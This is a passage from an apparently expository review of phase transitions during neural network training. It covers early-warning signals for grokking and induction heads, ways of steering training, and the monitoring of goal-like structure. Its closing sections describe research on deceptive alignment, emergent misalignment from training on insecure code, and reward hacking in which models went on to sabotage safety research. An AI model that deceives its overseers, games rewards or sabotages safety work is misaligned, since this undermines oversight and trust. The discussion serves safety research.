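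The method records the losses on a fixed set of probe examples over a sliding window of training steps. It then computes the covariance matrix of these losses across examples and summarises its eigenvalues with two numbers. The *spectral heat capacity* is the variance of the eigenvalues, and a rise in it is the proposed warning sign. The *participation ratio* is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. It estimates how many independent patterns of fluctuation are active.

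For example, if the losses on ten probe examples each have variance 1 and fluctuate independently, all ten eigenvalues are 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 10. If every pair of losses instead has a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 5.5 and the others are 0.5, so the heat capacity is 2.25 and the participation ratio is about 3. If all ten losses are perfectly correlated, the heat capacity is 9 and the participation ratio is 1.

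The order in which heat capacity and the participation ratio change may indicate the type of transition. If heat capacity rises first, that suggests a single direction dominates, whereas an earlier rise in the participation ratio suggests that several directions become less constrained before one dominates. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the losses, not second derivatives.

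Hennick and Corlouer tested the method in four settings: deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave more broadly. They knew when each transition happened and found that the heat capacity rose around it as their theory predicts, with no tuning in most cases. Howe points out that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with simpler methods. The experiments are therefore evidence that a rise in heat capacity accompanies known transitions, but they don't measure how well it forecasts unknown ones.

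The signal can give false alarms because related losses also move together when the network learns a skill gradually, and because a short window creates spurious correlations. With 100 examples and 20 steps, at most 19 eigenvalues can be non-zero, so the heat capacity is positive even if the losses are independent. A fair threshold would have to come from runs in which no transition occurs.

### When the order of two steps matters

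Xu measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. From the same weights, one copy of the network takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, and another copy does the reverse. The *commutator defect* is the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the lengths of the steps on A and B from the starting weights. To leading order in the learning rate, the distance is

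η²|H_B g_A − H_A g_B|,

where g is a batch's gradient and H its Hessian. If the loss surface has no curvature, the order makes no difference.

The main task in Xu (2026), *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, is SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level. A run counts as having grokked when it reaches at least 98 per cent accuracy on unseen commands in three consecutive tests. Of 13 runs, 12 grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in 11 of those.

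| Learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 14,500; 27,000; 14,000 |
| 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 800; none | 1,700; 2,500 |

Xu finds that the lead time grows as the 1.18 power of the grokking time, with an R² of 0.990, and concludes that the warning is most useful when training is slow. But the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, and the alarm always came early. If the alarm had sounded at step 1,000 in all 11 runs, whatever the network was doing, the same calculation would give a power of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. The fit is therefore almost no evidence that the alarm helps predict when grokking will happen.

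The law also cannot hold for longer runs, such as Xu's slowest, which took 115,000 steps. Beyond about 39,000 steps, the fitted lead time is longer than the whole wait for grokking, so the alarm would have to come before training starts.

The alarm times contain some information about when runs grok, with a rank correlation of about 0.69 across the 11 runs. Much of this correlation could reflect the learning rate, which the experimenter already knows. Two runs at a learning rate of 0.0005 both had an alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In a second task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, 15 of 16 runs grokked. At one learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm, at step 1,000, was the last to grok.

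The measured lead also depends on how grokking is defined. For the three SCAN runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the mean lead is 5,767 steps under the 98 per cent rule. It falls to 2,033 steps in another part of the paper, where Xu counts grokking from the first time accuracy reaches 95 per cent. A single crossing can also be misleading, because accuracy may drop back below the threshold. In the bracket task at the highest learning rate, accuracy crossed 98 per cent at least 80 times in each run. One run first reached 98 per cent at step 900 but did not stay there for three tests until step 11,900.

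False alarms are the larger problem. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but counts controls that grokked rather than controls that set off the alarm. Xu's earlier paper on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), is more informative. The alarm preceded grokking by 600 to 1,600 steps in the four operations that grokked at the standard learning rate. In two operations that never grokked, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the tenfold growth that is one of the alarm's conditions. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

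A one-weight example suggests why the defect can rise without a transition. Suppose two batches have equally curved losses, with minima at w = 0 and w = 0.1. The curvature then cancels out of the formula, leaving a defect of 0.1/(w(w − 0.1)) for w above 0.1. As w falls from 1 to 0.2, the defect grows 45-fold, from 0.11 to 5, because both gradients shrink as w approaches the minima. The loss landscape itself does not change. In a real network the curvature usually changes as well, so experiments would have to separate its effect from that of the shrinking gradients.

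### Entropy before grokking

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use the covariance of the network's internal representations, as Yang did. If pₖ is the share of the total variance along principal direction k, and there are d directions, their measure is

−Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d.

This measure equals 1 when the variance is the same in every direction and 0 when all of it lies in a single direction. It should fall as a network replaces memorized examples with the few circles needed for modular addition.

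In ten runs on modular addition, this entropy fell sharply an average of 1,020 steps before grokking, which came at step 14,360 on average. The entropy at the moment of grokking averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Truong and colleagues describe 0.609 as a critical value that the entropy passes before every network generalises, but at least one network generalised while its entropy was still above that value.

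They then predicted the remaining time from the distance to 0.609. The reported average error of about 4 per cent is for predictions made at the end of the wait, just before grokking. Over the whole wait, a 95 per cent prediction range extends about 6,000 steps either way. On average, the error first fell below 20 per cent about 12,000 steps before grokking. By comparison, always predicting step 14,360 would be within 20 per cent from the first step for any run that grokked between about steps 12,000 and 18,000.

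Even so, the entropy predicted the remaining time much better than the size of the weights did, with an R² of 0.51 against 0.07. Like the commutator defect, it can give false alarms. In simple feed-forward networks, the entropy collapsed but the networks never grokked. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, all ten runs grokked, but the collapse rule gave advance warning in only five.

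*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) measures correlations between gradients and includes negative controls. However, it aligns its runs by their known grokking times, so it locates the change in hindsight.

### Forecasting induction heads from a known precursor

Howe's forecasts start from how induction heads work. To continue A B C A B with C, the network has to find a token that came after an earlier B. An attention head in the first layer, called a *previous-token head*, copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head in the next layer can then search for the position marked "preceded by B". The previous-token head should therefore form before the induction head can work.

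Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. The event to be predicted was a large improvement in predicting repeated sequences, sustained over two consecutive tests. It occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed level.

The alarms came in almost the same order as the events (rank correlation 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the wait. Howe also tried the best possible threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight. It had the same rank correlation but a median lead of 50 steps, so it detected the change as it was happening. Early improvement in the copying behaviour itself did not usefully predict the timing (correlation −0.03).

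A correlation alone doesn't predict when an event will happen, so Howe used each alarm to predict a window of steps in which the event should fall. Howe used the errors in 15 runs to make the window wide enough to contain the event about 90 per cent of the time. The window ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and contained the event in all 15 of the remaining runs.

Always forecasting step 6,525, without looking at the network, would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, because runs with the same settings differed so little. The precursor reduced this uncertainty to about 150 steps either way, but the fixed forecast was available before training began.

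Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new settings. The window contained the event in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. Each test also included three blocked runs, none of which set off an alarm.

### A language built to fool the alarm

In the first language, a previous-token head was useful only where sequences repeated. It didn't form without repetition, so the blocked runs were a weak test of the alarm. Howe therefore designed a second language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. Ten networks were trained on a version without repetition, where induction heads would not help. All ten still formed the previous-token head and set off the alarm.

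A combined rule, which Howe chose before seeing the results, solved the problem. It required the previous-token head and an early improvement in copying to appear at the same test. It raised no alarms in the ten blocked runs, and in ten ordinary runs it ranked the event times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The head is a necessary part of the capability, and the improvement in copying shows that the network has begun to use the head for it.

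The fixed window failed in a different test. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843. The revised rule predicts that the event will occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. In a final blind test at a new learning rate, the event fell within that range in all 5 runs.

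This rule adapts to slower training but is considerably less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a window from about 6,100 to 7,480, almost 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 steps for the original window. All 30 events in the first experiment fell within 1,750 steps of each other. Howe has no tested explanation for the constant fraction.

### Forecasts of grokking that failed

Before turning to language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 existing runs. In some of them, interventions changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100. On image classifiers, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, 60 per cent of the delay, and raised no alarms in runs where grokking was structurally blocked.

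That forecaster failed when Howe applied it to runs with interventions. It relied on weight size to avoid false alarms, and the interventions changed the relation between weight size and grokking. A simpler probe of the representations' contents still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, though it was more prone to false alarms. Combining such a probe with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier theory restored 12,400 steps of warning.

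On the arithmetic tasks, no method kept false alarms to 5 per cent. Some blocked runs had already built much of the structure needed for generalisation, and they appeared to have made more progress than successful runs had before their events.

A label-free probe initially looked best, with a lead of 34,200 steps. When Howe tested it on new runs without changing its rule, it raised false alarms. Closer analysis showed that it had mostly detected whether a run had received an intervention. Generic signals such as the commutator defect and the spectral heat capacity could likewise separate successful runs from failed ones in one collection because they detect how the experimenter produced the two groups.

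### Small samples and single runs

Howe's study is the most thorough of these, but it has few runs. A window that contained the event only 75 per cent of the time would still contain it in all 10 runs about one time in 18. Howe saw no false alarms in 10 blocked runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Pooling all 33 of Howe's blocked runs lowers this limit to about 9 per cent, but those runs used different languages and versions of the rule.

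Howe and Xu each worked alone, and apparently no one else has replicated either set of forecasts. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before running the tests, which makes later changes easier to detect, but no outside body held the records. The networks with scored forecasts were very small. Howe's had two layers, and Xu's largest had about 1.5 million parameters.

Saved checkpoints of larger models support the order of events. Howe examined seven sets from three families of language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, and found that the previous-token head came before the copying ability in all three. After one billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had the head but not yet the ability. These checkpoints can't test the timing of individual runs, because each configuration has only one run. All five Pythia sets changed at about the same point, 2.1 billion tokens.

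That coincidence is consistent with a simpler method, a formula by Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) that Howe describes. The formula uses batch size, context length and word-pair statistics to predict when induction heads form. It makes the same prediction for every seed, but requires no measurement during training. A developer training one large model may learn more from such a formula than from an alarm calibrated on many small runs.

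An alarm like Howe's also requires researchers to know the precursor in advance, and for most capabilities they don't. Where they do, Howe recommends training additional models with the necessary data removed or the necessary part of the architecture blocked. Developers could do this at any scale, though they would have to train models that they expect to fail.

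## Can training be steered towards one strategy?

A warning that a network is about to change strategy is most useful if researchers can still influence the outcome. The theory of continuous splits suggests acting near the branch point, where a very small push can determine which branch a system takes.

### A small bias near the threshold

In the example with two data points and two prototypes, the branches m and −m are equally good. Adding a small bias h, which favours placing the first prototype on the right, changes the equilibrium condition to

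m = tanh(βm + h).

When m is small, this gives m ≈ h/(1 − β). A bias of 0.001 moves m to about 0.002 at β = 0.5 and to about 0.08 at β = 0.99. The shift is forty times as large at β = 0.99 because almost nothing pulls the prototypes back to the mean. As β rises further, m keeps growing on the favoured side, as in the tilted pitchfork described in the section on continuation.

Once the system is on the positive branch, a negative bias can move it off only by making that branch disappear. The branch disappears at a fold where m² = 1 − 1/β, and the bias needs a magnitude of at least βm − artanh m, evaluated at the positive m that satisfies this condition.

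| β | m on the positive branch, without bias | Bias needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.17 | 0.0007 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.056 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

A bias of 0.001 can still reverse the choice at β = 1.01. At β = 2, reversing it takes about 800 times as much bias as at β = 1.01.

This leverage comes from the flattening of the old solution, so it doesn't exist before a jump out of a solution that is still stable. Researchers also have to know which change to a training run would act as h, and in a network with millions of weights, most small changes don't point in the direction of the split.

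### The speed of cooling

A bias also has to compete with noise. Suppose β rises by r at each iteration, and each iteration adds the bias h and a random kick with standard deviation σ. While m is small, a single push made at a given β affects the eventual choice in proportion to

exp(−(β − 1)²/(2r)).

A push has the most effect near the threshold, because an earlier push fades before the threshold is reached and a later one comes when m has already grown. With r = 0.001, a push at β = 0.9 or β = 1.1 has less than 1 per cent of the effect of the same push at β = 1.

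Slower cooling lengthens the sensitive period, which favours the bias because it pushes the same way at every iteration while the noise partly cancels. In this approximation, the accumulated bias divided by the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is 1.88(h/σ)/r^(1/4), so doubling this ratio requires cooling sixteen times more slowly. If h is 0.001 and σ is 0.01, the system takes the favoured branch in about 72 per cent of runs when r = 0.01, 86 per cent when r = 0.001 and 97 per cent when r = 0.0001. If β jumps straight from 0.5 to 2, it does so in only about 59 per cent of runs.

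If training resembles this example, a temporary intervention should work best near the branch point. A lasting intervention can start much earlier, provided it is still active when the run reaches that point.

### Choosing a strategy through the training data

Training data can supply a bias that lasts for the whole run. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, developed a method for calculating which examples to add. It uses the local learning coefficient, the measure of a solution's complexity from singular learning theory. A solution's *susceptibility* to a training example is how much its coefficient changes when that example gets slightly more weight. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities and dμ is the desired change in the coefficients, the smallest change in the data that produces it is

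dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is a generalised inverse of χ. With two solutions, this roughly means adding examples that raise the coefficient of the unwanted solution more than that of the wanted one. When both solutions fit the data perfectly, raising one coefficient by 1 divides that solution's odds in the Bayesian posterior by n, the number of training examples. Gradient descent need not follow the posterior, as the networks that never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon showed.

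In the main test, small transformers judged whether a string of brackets was valid. One rule, Nested, requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The other, Equal-Count, requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the rules could be distinguished only with other strings, such as ")(". On these strings, a network scores 1 if it follows Nested and 0 if it follows Equal-Count.

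Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and used them to design two altered training sets. They then trained 100 new networks on each set and 100 on the original data, where the mean score was 0.310. Adding nearly nested strings led all 100 networks to settle on Equal-Count, with a mean score of 0.004. Adding strings with nearly equal counts raised the mean only to 0.497.

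The first set raised the coefficient of Nested solutions and left that of Equal-Count solutions almost unchanged, as planned. The second was supposed to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count solutions, but it lowered both coefficients, and lowered that of Nested solutions more. The method therefore predicted the direction of both changes, but the explanation held only for the first.

A simpler approach is to include data that only one rule handles well. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied the same question-forming task as Zhao and colleagues, in which networks can follow either grammatical structure or word order. The important training examples were *centre-embedded* sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main sentence, as in "the dogs that chase the cat bark". The networks saw these only in a side task of copying statements, so the question examples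 still fitted both rules.

None of the 50 networks learned the structural rule without centre-embedded sentences, even when the copying task contained other kinds of sentence. Most networks learned it when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. When only some were, the stable runs ended at either 100 or 0 per cent on the test sentences, while others kept moving back and forth between the two rules during training.

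The variety of the data also mattered. With fewer than 5 sentence structures among the centre-embedded examples, the networks memorised those structures. With between 5 and 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the networks reliably learned the structural rule. Data can therefore make one outcome very likely, but with intermediate mixtures the outcome depends heavily on the random seed. Both studies changed the data from the start of training, so they don't show whether the same change would work later.

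### Changing when a transition comes

Some interventions change when a network adopts a strategy but not which one it adopts. For example, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports an experiment on networks trained on addition modulo 59. The researchers measured the overall size of the weights when the networks generalised. They then repeated the runs from the same starting weights, rescaling the weights after every step to hold them at a fixed multiple of that size. The median network generalised at step 1,492 with the multiple set to 0.85 and at step 27,925 with it set to 1.30. Between 0.85 and 1.25, each increase of 0.1 in the multiple roughly doubled the delay.

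None of the networks whose weights were held at 1.30 times their usual size had generalised by step 20,000, but all of them did with longer training. Rescaling the weights only once changed the time to generalise by no more than about 15 per cent, because the weights drifted back to their usual size during training. Weight size also had much less effect in a transformer with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the network's internal signals and so makes the size of most weights matter less.

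Networks can also generalise after their structure is disturbed during training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reset two of a network's eight attention heads midway through training, usually between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This reduced the later differences between the heads, but the networks still generalised.

Wang and Murfet produced both kinds of effect with induction heads. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they changed how much certain words counted towards the loss, chiefly words in repeated sequences. Counting these words two or four times as much made induction heads form earlier. Not counting them at all almost entirely prevented the heads from forming during about 20,000 steps. Counting the words more speeds up a transition that would happen anyway, while ignoring them removes most of the reduction in loss that the transition would bring, much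 as in Howe's blocked runs.

### Critical learning periods

In biology, a *critical period* is a stage of development when a temporary deficit has lasting effects. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such periods in artificial networks by training them first on degraded data, such as blurred images, and then on clean data. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the main experiment, always giving an image classifier 160 epochs of training on clean data after the deficit. The longer the deficit had lasted, the lower the final accuracy. Starting with only 1,000 training examples instead of degraded images lowered accuracy even more.

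Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found similar critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Critical periods therefore don't require biological ageing or a nonlinear network. They depended on the network's depth and the structure of the data, and which features the network learned depended on competition between data sources.

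These experiments show that later training on good data may not fully undo an early deficit. They are weaker evidence about strategies, since a network can lose accuracy without solving the task in a different way. In the replication, longer deficits also ended later, so the design doesn't separate the effect of duration from that of timing. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that earlier studies placed critical periods early in training but offered no systematic way to find the epoch in which they end.

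### The same intervention at different times

A direct test of the theory would apply the same intervention, at the same strength and for the same duration, before, at and after a branch point, then continue training long enough to see the outcome. The few studies that do something similar identify the transition from the network's behaviour rather than from a loss of stability.

Lin and Wang (2026) carried out the largest such experiment in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They started with 70 training runs on three small tasks and branched new runs from many points on the plateau before generalisation. In each branch, they raised or lowered weight decay by one of ten amounts for 500 epochs, then restored it. This produced 239,260 branched runs.

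In one example, the network had to decide whether two numbers had the same parity. Pulses in weight decay before about epoch 5,000 changed when the network generalised, but not in a consistent direction. From about epoch 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay brought generalisation forward and weaker decay delayed it. Larger pulses had larger effects.

Lin and Wang also compared each pulsed network with its undisturbed counterpart when each first reached 95 per cent test accuracy. The test-loss barrier between the two fell towards zero as the pulses came later. Early pulses could therefore lead to a different generalising solution, while later ones mainly changed when the network generalised. Because all the networks had generalised, the comparison doesn't show that an early pulse can determine whether a network memorises or computes.

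The result for the odd-and-even task also applies to an unusual group of runs. Only 105 of 1,000 networks had a long plateau followed by a sharp, successful transition, and the main analysis used 30 of these. In modular addition, which needed no such selection, the barriers were low well before the effects on timing became orderly. Influence over the solution can therefore disappear at a different time from when influence over the timing becomes predictable.

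Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, tested more directly whether a network memorises answers or computes them. Each of eight symbols stood for a fixed rearrangement of 16 items, and a small transformer had to apply two rearrangements in turn. The test used pairs of symbols that had not appeared together in training. Ali applied weight decay during different parts of a 20,000-step run, with three seeds per setting.

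| Steps with weight decay | Mean accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 |

The middle period worked best, as the theory of cooling would suggest for a temporary push. Starting the 5,000-step period of weight decay at step 400 instead of step 0 raised accuracy to 0.93, although the two periods shared 4,600 steps. Either weight decay in the first 400 steps does harm, or the added steps between 5,000 and 5,400 made the difference. Harm seems more likely, because strong weight decay throughout training also left accuracy at chance. That would contradict Ali's conclusion that weight decay in the first quarter of training does nothing. In Ali's mathematical model, very early weight decay is harmless, so the model doesn't explain why the first period failed.

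The size of the effect also needs an independent check. In the algorithm as Ali writes it, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 6 per cent in total. The pattern recurred in four-layer networks and with ordinary gradient descent, but not in modular addition, where constant weight decay produced grokking five times faster than temporary weight decay.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT language models to fill in missing words. Between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, some attention heads normally begin to focus on grammatically related words, and grammatical ability improves soon afterwards. The researchers penalised this kind of attention from the start and removed the penalty at different steps. When they kept the penalty throughout training, the model began to rely on another strategy at about step 6,000 and did not develop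 the more complex grammatical abilities.

Removing the penalty at step 3,000 gave a better model than ordinary training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Removing it after the rival strategy had appeared lowered performance and blocked the grammatical attention heads long-term. Results were worst when the penalty ended while the rival strategy was appearing. This is good evidence that an early strategy can obstruct a later one. However, models whose penalty was removed later had also trained under it for longer, so timing may not be the only cause.

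*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Zekun Xu, 2026) comes closest to the direct test. Xu trained a video model with 8 billion weights by rewarding correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The unwanted strategy was to answer without using the order of the video frames. Xu measured it by shuffling the frames and counting how often the answer stayed the same. In ordinary training, the share of unchanged answers rose from about 0.76 to 0.91, mostly between steps 16 and 24.

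Xu then resumed training from checkpoints before, during and after this rise, adding the same penalty for 50 steps each time. The penalty applied when an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The share ended at 0.60 when the penalty started before the rise and at roughly 0.74 to 0.78 when it started during the rise. When the penalty started after the rise, the share stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88.

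The order of these results supports intervening early, but the final scores exaggerate the difference because the early run started lower. It fell by 0.16 from about 0.76, while the late run fell by up to 0.13 from about 0.91. The early penalty was still active when the shortcut would normally have formed, so the experiment tests a lasting bias rather than a brief push before the branch point. Each condition also had only one run.

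The reward makes the scores hard to interpret. Under this penalty, a correct answer that shuffling doesn't change earns 0, while a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1, so a model could raise its reward by answering wrongly, without using the video more. When Xu applied the same penalty from the start of training, accuracy eventually settled at 0.61, compared with 0.82 in ordinary training. Less reliable answers may therefore explain some of the fall in the shortcut score.

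### Replacing a strategy late in training

That longer run also shows that the shortcut was not permanent. Although the penalty was active from the first step, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67 within 150 steps. Fifty steps may therefore have been too few to test whether late correction works. Xu avoids calling the result true hysteresis, which could only be shown by raising and then lowering the strength of the penalty.

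Ali provides stronger evidence that late weight decay can replace memorising. Networks trained for 15,000 steps without weight decay, then with it for the final quarter of training, reached a mean accuracy of 0.74 on new pairs. Other networks trained without weight decay were still at chance after 20,000 steps. Ali reports in the introduction that the late condition ended at chance, but two sets of results give the higher figure. Late weight decay was less reliable than weight decay in the middle of training. When Ali compressed the same total amount into 2,000 late steps, mean accuracy was only 0.50, so late weight decay may need enough time as well as enough strength.

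In grokking, a network switches late in training from memorising to a general method, and in Carroll and colleagues' experiments some networks later switched from a general method to memorising. But a strategy that has been replaced in the network's behaviour may not disappear completely. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models keep internal traces of an early language after long training on another.

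## What could this offer for monitoring goal-like structure?

The strategies described so far are different ways of computing an answer. Systems that act over many steps can also differ in the outcomes their actions bring about. *Goal-like structure* is internal structure that directs a system's behaviour towards the same outcome even when the situation changes. This definition doesn't require the system to want anything. To test for this structure, researchers can change the situation, for instance by blocking the usual route, and check whether the behaviour adapts to reach the same outcome. They can also alter the internal structure and check whether the outcome changes.

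### Two goals that fit the same training data

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used *reinforcement learning* to train a network to move a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Reaching the cheese sooner earned a larger reward.

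If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose task Elliott and colleagues simplified, found that networks trained this way go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a network is still competent in a new situation but pursues an outcome that only coincided with the intended one during training.

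Elliott and colleagues therefore placed the cheese at random in a share of the episodes. When that share was 60 per cent, a typical run went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner and collected the cheese only if it lay on the way, so a developer who stopped training in this phase would have had a corner-seeking agent. Finally the mouse went straight to the cheese.

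The first phase shows why the changes of situation in the definition must be well chosen. Random moves up and left lead to the corner from every starting cell, so a simple reflex produces the same outcome each time. An obstacle that forced the mouse to move right or down first would distinguish this reflex from goal-like structure, but the open grid had no obstacles.

The local learning coefficient, singular learning theory's measure of complexity, rose at each transition, averaging 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third across 25 runs. Elliott and colleagues also proved that the free energy formula holds for a Bayesian version of reinforcement learning, with *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible reward, in place of the loss. If the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking solutions differed in regret by 0.01, the preferred solution would switch at about 250,000 episodes,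 given the measured coefficients. If random placements were ten times rarer, the regret gap would shrink to about 0.001 and the switch would come at about 3 million episodes. An unintended goal that is simpler than the intended one can therefore last longer when the training data rarely distinguish between them.

It is still unclear how closely gradient descent follows this formula. The coefficient rose during the transitions, not before them, so the experiment doesn't show that it gives advance warning.

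### Why timing could matter

If a model settles on a goal partway through training, it may be easier to correct before that point. Tests may also become less informative later. A model that has learned what its developers look for could behave as intended during training because doing so serves a different goal, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered two accounts of how training selects among models that perform equally well.

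When training is highly path-dependent, the goal a model ends up with depends on the order in which it learns things. Early in training, the model acquires a *proxy goal*, which correlates with the intended goal but differs from it, as its understanding of the world improves. If training corrects the proxy first, the model ends up with the intended goal. But if the model first learns how its training works, it may earn full reward while keeping the proxy. Training then no longer pushes the proxy towards the intended goal.

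If path dependence is low, training runs end with much the same model whatever route they take, because the result depends on what kinds of solution training favours overall, such as simpler ones. Developers could use one completed run to predict the result of the next, and would gain more from changing the data or architecture than from watching for a critical moment. They would have to monitor every run if path dependence were high.

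In the experiments described in earlier sections, networks that differed only in their random seed settled on different grammatical rules, while large language models with different seeds became less alike and then more alike.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists related questions for the Alignment Project, a research programme of the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body. They include:

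- Does training pass through phases with different *mesa-objectives*, or with none? A mesa-objective is the objective of an optimisation process that training has created inside the network.
- Which few variables distinguish the phases, and can developers monitor them cheaply at scale?
- Do models learn most of their goal-like representations during critical periods?
- How do phases and transitions work in reinforcement learning, where the data change as the model improves?
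- How little could developers record during training and still detect an internal optimiser afterwards?
- Can researchers define a *deceptive-goal indicator*, a measurable statistic that correlates with a concealed objective, and forecast the scale at which it spikes?
- Is one intervention at a critical moment enough, or does training need continuous control?

UK AISI was not aware of earlier work on the questions about mesa-objectives, reinforcement learning or the deceptive-goal indicator. The cheese experiment begins to answer the reinforcement learning question, but on a very small task.

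### Broad misalignment from narrow training

The nearest evidence from language models concerns changes in character. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user and it began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. The change persists across situations, as goal-like structure would, but the malicious answers don't necessarily serve a single outcome.

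Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training only a very small set of added weights, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. At each training step, they measured the cosine similarity between the direction from the current weights to those five steps earlier and the direction from the current weights to those five steps later. This similarity is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it reverses.

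This measure spiked at about step 200, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur when the model was misaligned a second time. The transition Turner and colleagues reported may be real in their setting, but the measure did not reliably indicate a change in behaviour in a close replication.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found changes in alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour during such training. They also found that alignment deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A monitor that measured the overall change in a model's outputs would therefore mostly detect changes in style.

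Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly misaligned in both seeds, while three others did so in one seed. In five of the seven affected runs, they found a checkpoint where the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task but was not yet significantly misaligned. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this checkpoint came at step 8 of 40.

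Stopping training early can help, although a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small change. Schreiber and Goldstein found suitable checkpoints by testing each one, without forecasting when misalignment would appear.

The change can also be gradual. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell. If so, when the change seems to happen depends on the chosen threshold, as it does for many capabilities that seem to appear suddenly.

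An internal signal can appear before the behaviour does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in models that training had made misaligned.

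In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, the feature was noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that level, and rose only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature therefore gives a warning as the share of bad data increases, but each mixture was a separate training run, so the result doesn't show how early a warning would come within a run.

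### Learning to exploit rewards

Misalignment can also appear during reinforcement learning. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by ending a program before its tests run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on real training tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

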